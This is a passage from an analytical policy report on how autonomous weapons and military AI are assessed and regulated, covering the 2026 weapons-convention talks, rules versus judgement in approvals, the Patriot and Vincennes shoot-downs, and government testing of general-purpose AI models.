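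A minimum time per decision also limits how many weapons one person can supervise. An operator who must spend five seconds on each decision can make at most 12 a minute. If 20 munitions find possible targets in the same minute, eight will have to wait or go unchecked. A legal limit on the number of weapons per operator might protect human judgement as much as a minimum decision time.

### Laws that age

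One objection to writing any such number into law is that it will soon be wrong. Five seconds may be far too little with today's displays and more than enough with better ones. If a field trial showed that crews needed eight, the Pentagon could correct a manual in weeks, while Congress would have to pass another law.

A statute can also unintentionally delay the deployment of weapons. ARI wants Congress to require every military AI system to meet standards of robustness, human oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The developer would supply a "model card" listing the training data and its gaps, known failures, and uses for which the system should not be fielded. A small company may not have that evidence until the Army pays for trials. If a model is retrained monthly, a certificate issued at contract award will no longer describe it accurately a year later.

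One of the group's examples supports both sides of the argument. Engineers first trained Maven's image recognition on data from the Middle East. When analysts used it to follow refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it worked poorly until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine. A model card might have warned the analysts. But if the law had required a new certificate for the new region, they would have had to wait for it during an invasion.

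ARI replies that waiting has disadvantages too. Once a program is under way, it gains supporters in industry and Congress, units come to depend on the weapon, and doctrine adapts to it. Congress can therefore impose a requirement much more easily while a weapon is still a proposal than after the Army has bought 2,000 of them. This seems right, and it is a reason to legislate soon, though not necessarily to put a numerical threshold in the law.

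A law could instead require the Pentagon to set its own limit before trials of an autonomous weapon began, stated as a maximum rate of unintended engagements and a confidence level. Officials would then have to tell the defence committees if they fielded a weapon that had failed to meet it. Such a law would not need amending whenever displays or radio links improved. Legislators would still depend on the Pentagon's test results, often in classified form. The Pentagon could also set a lenient limit, but it would have to put that choice on record, which no one has to do now.

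### What the Geneva draft would limit

Probably the best argument for letting states set limits together is that people in the area where a munition searches for targets usually have no vote in the country that launched it. A shared limit would also weaken the claim that one side's caution gives the other an advantage.

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons before the convention's November 2026 review conference, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

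The experts' draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the law of war. States would limit the types of targets other autonomous weapons can attack, and how long and over what area they can operate, and would keep them under human control.

Few of these limits set a measured level of risk. The prohibition largely repeats existing law, which legal reviews of weapons already apply, and the example munition would presumably pass such a review. The requirement of human control is about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

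Limits on time and area come closer, because they reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. If a smaller search area means that the example munition inspects ten civilian vehicles instead of 50, its chance of attacking one falls from about 40 per cent to about 10 per cent. But the draft lets each state choose the figures, so one government could limit searches to five square kilometres and another to 500.

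The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would go further. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. A ban on targeting people is relatively clear, although it leaves open how to treat weapons that target crewed tanks. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need its own threshold, because somebody has to decide how many test flights, with how few errors, make a weapon predictable.

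Either version would be hard to enforce. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that does not by a single software setting. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, would look the same from outside whichever rule its users followed.

### What the 2026 conference decided

The conference ended on 21 November after all-night talks. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

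About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating them, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal. Russia was also the most obstructive on procedure. Its objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

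The American and Russian governments have long maintained that the existing law of war is sufficient. This fits the American view that no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon.

China has taken a position between the two camps. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn by themselves beyond what people expect. A weapon would seem to need all five features to qualify, so an abort command might be enough to exempt the example munition. China could support such a narrow prohibition without giving up much.

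More surprisingly, Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), although many drones in its war with Russia already use AI for the final approach. A country can evidently use autonomy in its own defence and still see value in common limits, especially if they would bind its enemy.

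Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in a forum that does not require consensus. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in October 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations on an instrument. Governments also went outside the convention in 1997 to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them could still influence what other armies buy and what companies are willing to sell, but it would not bind three of the countries most able to build such weapons.

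## Do fixed templates or case-specific judgement work better?

A treaty or statute tends to set the same limit for every weapon and place, and armed forces must decide whether their own procedures should do the same. A *template* is a form, matrix or checklist that officials apply in the same way to every system. *Case-specific judgement* is an assessment of one system, in one use and setting, by people who must give their reasons.

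The main attraction of a template is consistency. If two offices assess the example munition on the same form, with the same definition of a mishap and the same unit of exposure, their answers should differ only where their evidence does. A form is also quick to complete, and easy to audit because an inspector can see which boxes are empty. Another service can reuse the result with less effort. A template also gives testers some protection against pressure, because they can point to a rule that requires 300 flights instead of having to persuade a general who wants fewer.

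Case-specific judgement can deal with hazards that nobody foresaw when designing the template. A checklist written for desert warfare won't have a box for farm machinery, but an officer who knows the region might mention it. Judgement can also fit the answer to the setting. But it is slow and hard to check afterwards, and it tends to drift towards what the most senior person in the room wants to hear.

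### One test score, two places

The case against a single fixed accuracy figure is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that the munition's software flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles it sees and 1 per cent of the civilian ones. The Army uses it in a farming district, where 1 vehicle in 50 is military, and at the front, where half of them are. In each place the software sees 5,000 vehicles:

| | Farming district | Front |
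|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 2,500 |
| Civilian vehicles | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 95 | 2,375 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 49 | 25 |
| Civilian share of flagged vehicles | 34% | 1% |

In both places, the software passes a template that requires at least 95 per cent detection and at most 1 per cent false flags. But if each munition attacks the first vehicle it flags, about one attack in three hits a civilian vehicle in the farming district, compared with one in a hundred at the front.

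The Army could tighten the requirement until the software was safe enough for the district. To bring the civilian share there down to 1 per cent, the software could wrongly flag only about 1 civilian vehicle in 5,000. The Army would have to test it on about 15,000 civilian vehicles in a row without a mistake to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The stricter requirement would also keep the munition away from the front, where it doesn't need to be that accurate.

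A better solution is to change what the template measures. If *m* is the share of vehicles that are military, *d* the rate at which the software detects them and *f* the rate at which it wrongly flags civilian ones, then the civilian share of flagged vehicles is:

(1 − *m*) × *f* / [(1 − *m*) × *f* + *m* × *d*]

The Army can fix this formula and a limit on the result, then enter the local value of *m* each time. Using the same template, it would approve the munition for the front and refuse it for the district.

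Someone still has to estimate *m*, which takes judgement. If an intelligence officer believes that 1 vehicle in 10 is military, the formula gives a civilian share of about 9 per cent. If only 1 in 50 is military, the actual civilian share is 34 per cent. The mix also changes during a campaign, because each tank the munitions destroy lowers the military share of the remaining vehicles. Later launches are therefore riskier than the first ones, even with the same software.

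Air defence crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq faced a far more lopsided mix. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, studied the Patriot system, which was used in that war mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Patriot batteries actually fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three people, so 2 of their 11 targets were wrong even though the system almost always left friendly aircraft alone.

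### A Tornado and an airliner

One of the two aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to electronic identification requests. Its criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were "very broad". The board of inquiry thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to have.

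This template wasn't suited to any particular place. It was only one of eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew saw little of the wider air picture because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

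The crew had about a minute to use their judgement, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, with little on Iraqi weapons or recognising false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement, which the board did not consider robust enough. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic operation would have suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and recommended giving operators more control.

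More control would not have saved Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had told their captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

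The mistake began with a single identification reply in a code that Iranian F-14s used. The operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Once the crew believed the airliner was an F-14, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own screen must have shown it climbing. The investigators, advised by a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort what they see to fit what they expect. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the petty officer's reports without checking the display in front of him.

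Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the unidentified aircraft was closing in, did not answer warnings and could also have attacked from its true altitude. Fogarty worked for Central Command, which was responsible for the ship, so his verdict that nobody was negligent deserves some caution, though the recordings are harder to dispute.

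The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification from their computer, whereas the crew of the Vincennes came to disbelieve correct data. The cruiser's combat system left people to identify the type of aircraft. The recommendations in both cases included new fixed procedures, even though the Patriot crew's mistake might suggest a need for more judgement. Fogarty observed that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean and asked for a fleet-wide "identification matrix" for crowded airspace. After the Tornado accident, the commander of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an identification check with a controller after take-off, which would probably have revealed the fault.

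A badly chosen rule could have made things worse. Fogarty also proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran to be harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 was assigned an altitude of 14,000 feet, so it would have failed this test, although Fogarty wanted airlines to change their routes so that they climbed to 25,000 feet over land before crossing. Crist rejected the message because talks through the international civil aviation body were already covering the subject.

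On the Vincennes, a rule requiring someone else to read the altitude off the screen before the captain fired would have taken seconds to follow and might have prevented the disaster. It would not have helped the Patriot crew, whose screen was wrong. They needed a second source of information, such as a working link to their headquarters.

Two accidents can't show how often rules or people fail, because nobody holds an inquiry into a correct decision. The captain of the Vincennes had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he used his judgement and waited. Failing to fire can also be deadly. In May 1987 the American frigate USS Stark did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship, killing 37 sailors. Fogarty lists that attack among the influences on the Vincennes captain's decision.

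### When everyone fills in the same form

There is also evidence on templates for AI risk specifically, though it comes from civilian infrastructure. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for sectors such as energy, water and the defence industry to assess the risks of AI in those sectors, and the Department of Homeland Security gave them a template. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, compared the 17 resulting assessments with six steps of a sound risk assessment.

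| Step | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 in full, 2 in part |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 in full |
| Identify potential risks | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None in full |
| Identify safety measures | 16 in full, 1 not at all |
| Match safety measures to risks | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

Only one of the 17 assessments covered how likely a harm was. The other 16 described what might go wrong, but readers could not use them to rank the dangers or decide which safety measures to fund.

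The weak results match the omissions in the template. The Department of Homeland Security did not ask how likely a harm was, how high the risk was, or which risk each safety measure addressed, and most agencies told the auditors they had followed the template. But the agencies also had only 90 days and little data on AI failures in their sectors, so the results are not strong evidence that people answer only what a form asks. Even with a better template, the 17 estimates of likelihood might have been guesses.

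A shared template can spread one omission to everyone who uses it, but in this case it also made the omission easy to find. If each agency had invented its own method, GAO would have had to work through 17 separate documents, some perhaps better than the template and others much worse.

Correcting a template can take years, even though templates are meant to be quick. In August 2024, the department issued a revised version that still did not fully deal with likelihood, and it promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. As of February 2026, GAO listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. The department blamed the delay on a wider review of infrastructure policy. If an army took three years to add a missing question to its approval form, it would approve many weapons in the meantime without considering that question.

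### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, and the formulas have done surprisingly well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies, mostly on health and human behaviour, that compared statistical rules with trained professionals in predicting the same outcomes. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly lost in fewer than one in six. One reason is that a rule is more consistent than a tired professional, who may give different answers when the facts are the same.

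The rule can be simple. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas giving every factor equal weight often predicted better than experts. This is encouraging for checklists because it suggests that choosing the right questions matters more than weighting the answers precisely.

However, most of this research is about outcomes that happen often, such as whether a patient relapses. Researchers can fit a formula to hundreds of past cases and check it on hundreds more. Unintended engagements are too rare for that. The invasion of Iraq produced two Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft, in different circumstances, and a formula derived from two cases is of little use. Experts have the same two cases to learn from, and they learn best from quick and regular feedback, which rare accidents don't provide. The research therefore gives no good reason to prefer rules or judgement for rare events. It does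 support using rules for the more frequent things that go into an estimate, such as how often the classifier errs in poor light.

Paul Meehl, who started this line of research, gave the best-known reason for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. But experts too often think they have found such an exception. The crew of the Vincennes thought so when they received a single reply in an F-14's code, and they gave it more weight than everything else on their screens. A second person should therefore have to confirm the fact behind an exception, at least where there is time.

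### Mixed designs

Most serious proposals for military AI combine a fixed structure with local judgement. Shanahan, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published on the legal blog Opinio Juris in 2024, suggests five levels of risk. He is a retired American general who was the first director of Project Maven, and he developed the idea with officials and experts from several countries, starting from a model by the retired Indian general R.S. Panwar. The levels are:

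1. weapons with excessive risk, which most states would agree not to use or even develop, such as AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons;
2. permitted weapons with high risk;
3. permitted weapons with medium risk;
4. critical decision support, meaning software tied directly to fighting, for example to plan attacks;
5. non-critical decision support, such as personnel or finance software.

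Shanahan rejects a universal framework that ignores a system's features, its intended effects and the context of its use. Assessors would therefore consider how lethal and how autonomous a weapon is, whether it is mainly offensive, whether its effects are reversible, and whether the final decision to attack is made on board or elsewhere in a network. They would also consider urgency, how ready the technology and its users are, and the disadvantages of going without it.

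The example munition would probably be in level 2, because it is lethal, offensive, autonomous and self-contained. The headquarters program that assigns its search area would be in level 4. Including the program is an improvement on Directive 3000.09, which may not cover it. But Shanahan thinks the tolerance for risk might be higher in level 4 than for weapons, and a higher tolerance is hard to defend for a program that can send a munition to the wrong village.

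Shanahan's treatment of defence is also questionable. He would normally rate purely defensive autonomous systems as medium risk, yet the Patriot and Vincennes crews both fired in self-defence and together killed 292 people who were not attacking. Defensive weapons often have to act fastest and close to friendly or civilian traffic. The word "normally" lets assessors choose a higher level, but Shanahan gives no rule for combining the factors, so two panels could easily rate the same air-defence system differently.

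In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) propose dropping "autonomous weapons" as a category and assessing each autonomous function instead, such as navigation or target recognition. A public, international database would have four entries for each function: a description, the intended uses, the programming techniques and the known risks. The developer of each weapon would keep a separate, probably secret database with 11 entries, which also cover the parts of the system and the dangers at each stage from design to deployment.

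The questions are the same for every system, but the answers are specific to each one. For facial recognition, one of the questions about testing is what a recognition rate of 96 per cent "mean[s] exactly". A buyer should ask the same about the software in the farming district. Conn and colleagues also want developers to list risks that arise only when functions work together. In the example munition, neither the navigation nor the classifier would look especially dangerous by itself, but a navigation error of a few kilometres could carry a classifier tested on desert into a suburb.

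They don't set a threshold or say who could stop a weapon if an answer is bad, so their method would inform a decision but not determine it. Secrecy is another problem. An army that found that a hot engine fools its classifier would be reluctant to publish this, because an enemy could use it to build decoys. The public database might therefore lack the risks that other armies most need to know about.

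Collateral damage estimation is the mixed design that armed forces have used most. Before a planned American strike, targeting staff work through as many as five levels of analysis. They first check whether anything civilian lies within a standard distance of the target. If so, they see whether a smaller weapon or a different fuse would spare it, and at the last level they estimate how many civilians would die. The method is the same everywhere, but the number of expected civilian deaths that commanders will tolerate has varied by operation. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. In some later operations the equivalent threshold was zero.

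This division spares analysts from deciding what a civilian life is worth in a given war and stops commanders from quietly changing how analysts count. But such a cut-off only moves the decision to someone more senior. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had sent Rumsfeld more than 50 strikes above the limit and that he had approved all of them. The limit may still have led planners to redesign other strikes to stay below it.

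The method would also need changes before it could cover the example munition. It starts from a target people have already identified and estimates the harm to anyone nearby, leaving out malfunctions and people who happen to drive past. The munition finds its own target, and its main danger is attacking the wrong one. Planners could add this risk to the estimate using the local mix of vehicles. If each civilian vehicle carries two people and an attack kills both, the expected number of deaths from wrong targets is about 0.7 per attack in the farming district and 0.02 at the front. With a cut-off of 0.1, a local commander could approve launches at the front but would have to ask a superior about the district.

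### What to fix and what to leave open

A fixed template suits choices that people are tempted to change once they have seen the results, such as the definition of an error, the unit of exposure, the confidence level and the formula that turns test scores into a risk. It also keeps these choices the same across similar weapons. Templates also help record the routine facts that someone will need after an accident, such as which software version was in use and who approved it.

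Local inputs, and anything the form's designers could not have known, require judgement. Someone has to estimate how many of a district's vehicles are military, guess what the enemy will try, and decide how many civilian deaths the target could justify. The form could require an officer who knows the area to name a danger the other questions don't cover. It could also require written reasons for each local estimate, so that an auditor can compare them with what happened.

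Departures from the template need their own rule. It seems sensible to let assessors apply a stricter limit on their own authority and require a more senior official to approve a looser one. The attack on the USS Stark is a reason to record stricter limits as well as looser ones, because an air-defence crew that must wait for extra confirmation may be killed before it can fire.

Approval should also state in advance what would force a fresh review. For the changes that Directive 3000.09 leaves vague, it could name any retraining of the software, any new type of target and any decoy missing from the trials. The evidence suggests some further triggers for the example munition:

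- the estimated share of military vehicles in the search area falls below the figure behind the approval, say 1 in 10;
- a safeguard is missing, as when the Patriot battery went to war before its communications equipment arrived;
- the crew's roles change, as on the Vincennes, where the captain had reorganised his air-defence team for the Gulf and left an inexperienced officer in a key post;
- a munition attacks the wrong vehicle, or a crew stops one just before it does.

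Some of these can happen overnight, and a full review takes much longer, so the approval has to say what crews may do in the meantime. After a missing safeguard or a wrong strike, crews could by default stop launching, or launch only with a person confirming each target, until someone with the authority to accept the new risk has looked at it.

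## Why do agencies reach different answers about the same system?

An official who reviews the example munition after a wrong strike will probably have separate assessments from safety engineers, testers, lawyers and security specialists, and possibly a warning about decoys from intelligence analysts. These assessments can disagree even if everyone worked carefully, because each group asked a different question and answered it in a different unit.

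### Six ways to assess a system

| Technique | Who uses it | What it measures | Unit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Safety engineers in the weapon's program | How likely and how severe mishaps are | Mishaps per launch or flight hour | Wrong strikes with no fault behind them |
| Operational testing | Military test organisations | Whether ordinary crews can do the job in realistic conditions | Share of missions that succeed | Rare errors, and tricks nobody tried |
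| Weapons legal review | Military lawyers | Whether a force can use the weapon lawfully | None: lawful, lawful with limits, or unlawful | How often a lawful weapon errs |
| Cybersecurity authorisation | Security assessors and an authorising official | How well the system resists intruders | Protections in place, weaknesses found | Errors that need no intruder |
| Benchmark and adversarial testing | Government AI institutes, security agencies, developers | What a general-purpose model can do, or what people can make it do | Share of tasks solved or harmful requests answered | What happens once the model is part of a weapon |
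| Intelligence assessment | Intelligence agencies | What foreign systems can do | Words for likelihood, plus a level of confidence | Whatever the sources did not see |

In a cybersecurity authorisation, an official decides whether a system is secure enough to connect and run. American agencies first categorise the system by the damage an intruder could do by reading or altering its data or by shutting it down. The category determines which protections the system needs. Assessors check those protections, and the official accepts or refuses the remaining weaknesses. For the example munition, assessors would check whether it accepts new software from anyone who plugs in a cable, but not how often it mistakes excavators for tanks when nobody has tampered with it.

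Intelligence analysts can't fly an enemy's munition 300 times, so they infer what it can do from wreckage, intercepted messages and pictures, and they report in words. American analytic standards tie each word to a range, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and treat confidence in the evidence separately. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise foreign AI that could threaten the United States. That includes how other countries use and govern AI, and most of this information has no error rate.

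Tests of general-purpose models take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software can usually score. In adversarial testing, people try to make the model do something it should refuse. An uplift study gives one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compares how well they do at a task, such as one related to growing a pathogen. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* covers benchmarks and uplift studies, and draws on psychology, economics and machine learning.

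### One munition, four reviews

Suppose that the munition has completed its 300 trial flights without a wrong strike, and the Army sends it to four reviews. (The outcomes are invented.)

The lawyers approve the weapon because a crew can direct it at armoured vehicles in a limited area and no rule forbids such a weapon. They add that crews should not use it over towns.

The safety engineers rate the risk High, because 300 flights without an error can't rule out an error rate of almost 1 per cent. A High rating still allows approval, and the Army's acquisition executive accepts the risk on condition that the munition breaks off its attack if it loses contact with the crew.

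The operational testers fail the munition. The Army requires 7 in 10 launches against a tank column to destroy a tank. When the testers fly the munition again with an opposing team jamming the radio link, it breaks off so many attacks that only 4 in 10 launches succeed.

The authorising official for cybersecurity also refuses it. Assessors have found that the maintenance port does not check where new software comes from, so anyone with a few minutes alone with a munition could change what it attacks. The trial flights could not have revealed this, because nobody tampered with the munitions.

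These reviewers are all correct. The munition is lawful, its safety risk is acceptable to the person entitled to accept it, it doesn't work well enough under jamming, and it is easy to sabotage. The failure under jamming results from the condition on the safety approval. If the program drops that condition, the munition may pass the operational test, but the engineers will have to estimate the risk again.

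Fixing the maintenance port creates a similar problem, because it requires new software that wasn't tested in the 300 flights. When a program goes through its reviews one at a time, the changes it makes to pass one review can therefore undermine an earlier approval.

### What "high" means in each office

Officials cannot directly compare the ratings from these reviews because the same words mean different things from one review to another.

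Agencies use "high" to mean different things. In the Pentagon's safety standard, a "High" risk rating combines the probability of a mishap with its severity. In the American government's scheme for categorising computer systems, "high" describes only how much harm an intrusion would do, so a well-defended munition and an undefended one can get the same rating. An intelligence analyst with "high confidence" has good evidence for a judgment, which may be that a threat is small. On a test of hacking skill, a high score means that the model is more useful to both attackers and defenders.

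Context changes the meaning as well. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an industry body, points out that the same model output can be low risk in one setting and dangerous in another. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

A briefing slide might list the munition's safety risk as High, its security category as Moderate and the threat from decoys as "likely, low confidence". Averaging these into "medium" would be meaningless. Worse, an official may ignore the decoys because the slide says "low confidence". Suppose analysts put the chance that the enemy has effective decoys at 60 per cent, and testers think wrong strikes would rise from 1 per cent of launches to 10 per cent if it does. The expected rate is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10, or 6.4 per cent, and the decoys account for nearly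 all of it. Low confidence is a reason to look for better evidence, or to restrict the munition until that evidence is available.

This translation worked because both groups' findings were about the same quantity, wrong strikes per launch. It would not work for the legal review, which is about what is permitted, or for the open maintenance port, because nobody can sensibly estimate how likely an enemy is to find it.

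Agencies can also agree on what a system does but disagree on whether that is good. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that two of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, were subject to export controls. His department reportedly worried that Chinese or Russian military or intelligence users might get hold of them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and code-breaking, reportedly kept using an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, because it is good at finding flaws in software. Fudan University's analysis attributes the difference to the agencies' missions, since Commerce worries about capabilities leaking while the NSA values them.

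The models and the legal questions were different, so the two agencies did not strictly contradict each other. Still, more testing would not have brought them closer, because the better the models proved at finding flaws, the stronger both positions would have become.

### Who tests general-purpose models?

The main civilian AI tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. By February 2026 it had released draft practices for automated benchmark tests and invited public comment on them, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes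 Consensus Areas* (2026). Other governments have used the code it published for running cyber tests.

The Energy Department's laboratories know how nuclear weapons work, so they can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build one. Much of this work is secret. One public example is a filter that the department's nuclear security agency and Anthropic developed to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. That figure measures how well the filter sorts conversations, not how much the model knows about weapons.

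The UK AI Security Institute publishes more of its tools than most such bodies. The published tools include Inspect, a framework for running tests, and HiBayES, a statistical method that estimates how much the model, the task and the settings each contribute to a score. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also mentions a new engineering playbook for evaluators.

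These bodies mainly ask whether a model would help someone cause harm with a computer, a pathogen or a bomb. Their results are little help to an army that wants to know how reliable a headquarters program built on the model would be. In a 2026 post, which the British institute summarises, Singapore's AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to test the whole system, not only the model inside it, in a realistic environment with representative data.

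### The voluntary tests of June 2026

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gave the NSA a central role in testing the most advanced models. It told the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. The process is to measure advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

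Developers who choose to take part can ask whether a model qualifies. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The draft had proposed a 90-day window, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness.

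Crossing the threshold therefore triggers closer attention but does not stop a release. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall well below it and still give good advice on nerve agents. The NSA may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but outsiders who don't know the tasks or settings will find it hard to compare a classified score with one from CAISI or the British institute.

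Keeping these tests secret is reasonable, because attackers could use a published test of how to attack a power grid, and developers could train their models on it. But test settings can change a score a great deal, as governments found when they tested the same models together.

### Three institutes, one model

In 2024 governments formed a network of AI institutes, which has since been renamed and now includes nine countries and the European Union. The network published a pilot exercise in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

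| Score (%) | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths, after the teams compared code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All the teams gave the model eight worked maths examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's first score was lower because the teams' software differed in how it extracted the answer from the text and how much it let the model write. Before the correction, the model seemed to get about 10 per cent of the test problems wrong in Singapore and 4 per cent in the United States.

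On the reading test, the teams deliberately used different instructions. The British and Singaporean teams kept theirs basic, while the Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining their prompt. The British and American scores were more than nine points apart, although each had a margin of error below half a point. Those margins account only for chance variation within one set-up, and the choice of set-up affected the scores far more.

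The network's next exercise tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. A language model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) explains that the human reviewers found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. This time the members had agreed on prompts for the cyber tests in advance, which made the results quicker to review.

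The largest exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part, and the United States is not listed among them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British, Australian and EU teams ran two models on two sets of hacking puzzles, then changed one setting at a time, such as the prompt, the available tools or the amount of text the model could use.

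Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling the text limit, for example, solved almost no extra puzzles. The choice of puzzles mattered most, since the models solved about 8 to 11 per cent of one set and 57 to 68 per cent of the other. If two agencies each used a different set, one could call a model a capable hacker and the other might call the same model harmless. One of the models also did worse when the testers made its output more random, but it is unclear which, because Seah and colleagues name one model in their results and the other in their key findings, presumably by mistake.

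How an agency counts successes can matter as much as which puzzles it uses. One of the models solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but not others. A model that solves a puzzle 1 time in 5 has an average score of 20 per cent, but an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. An agency worried about hackers should probably use the chance of at least one success, because a hacker can keep trying, while an army that relies on the model for each decision needs the average.

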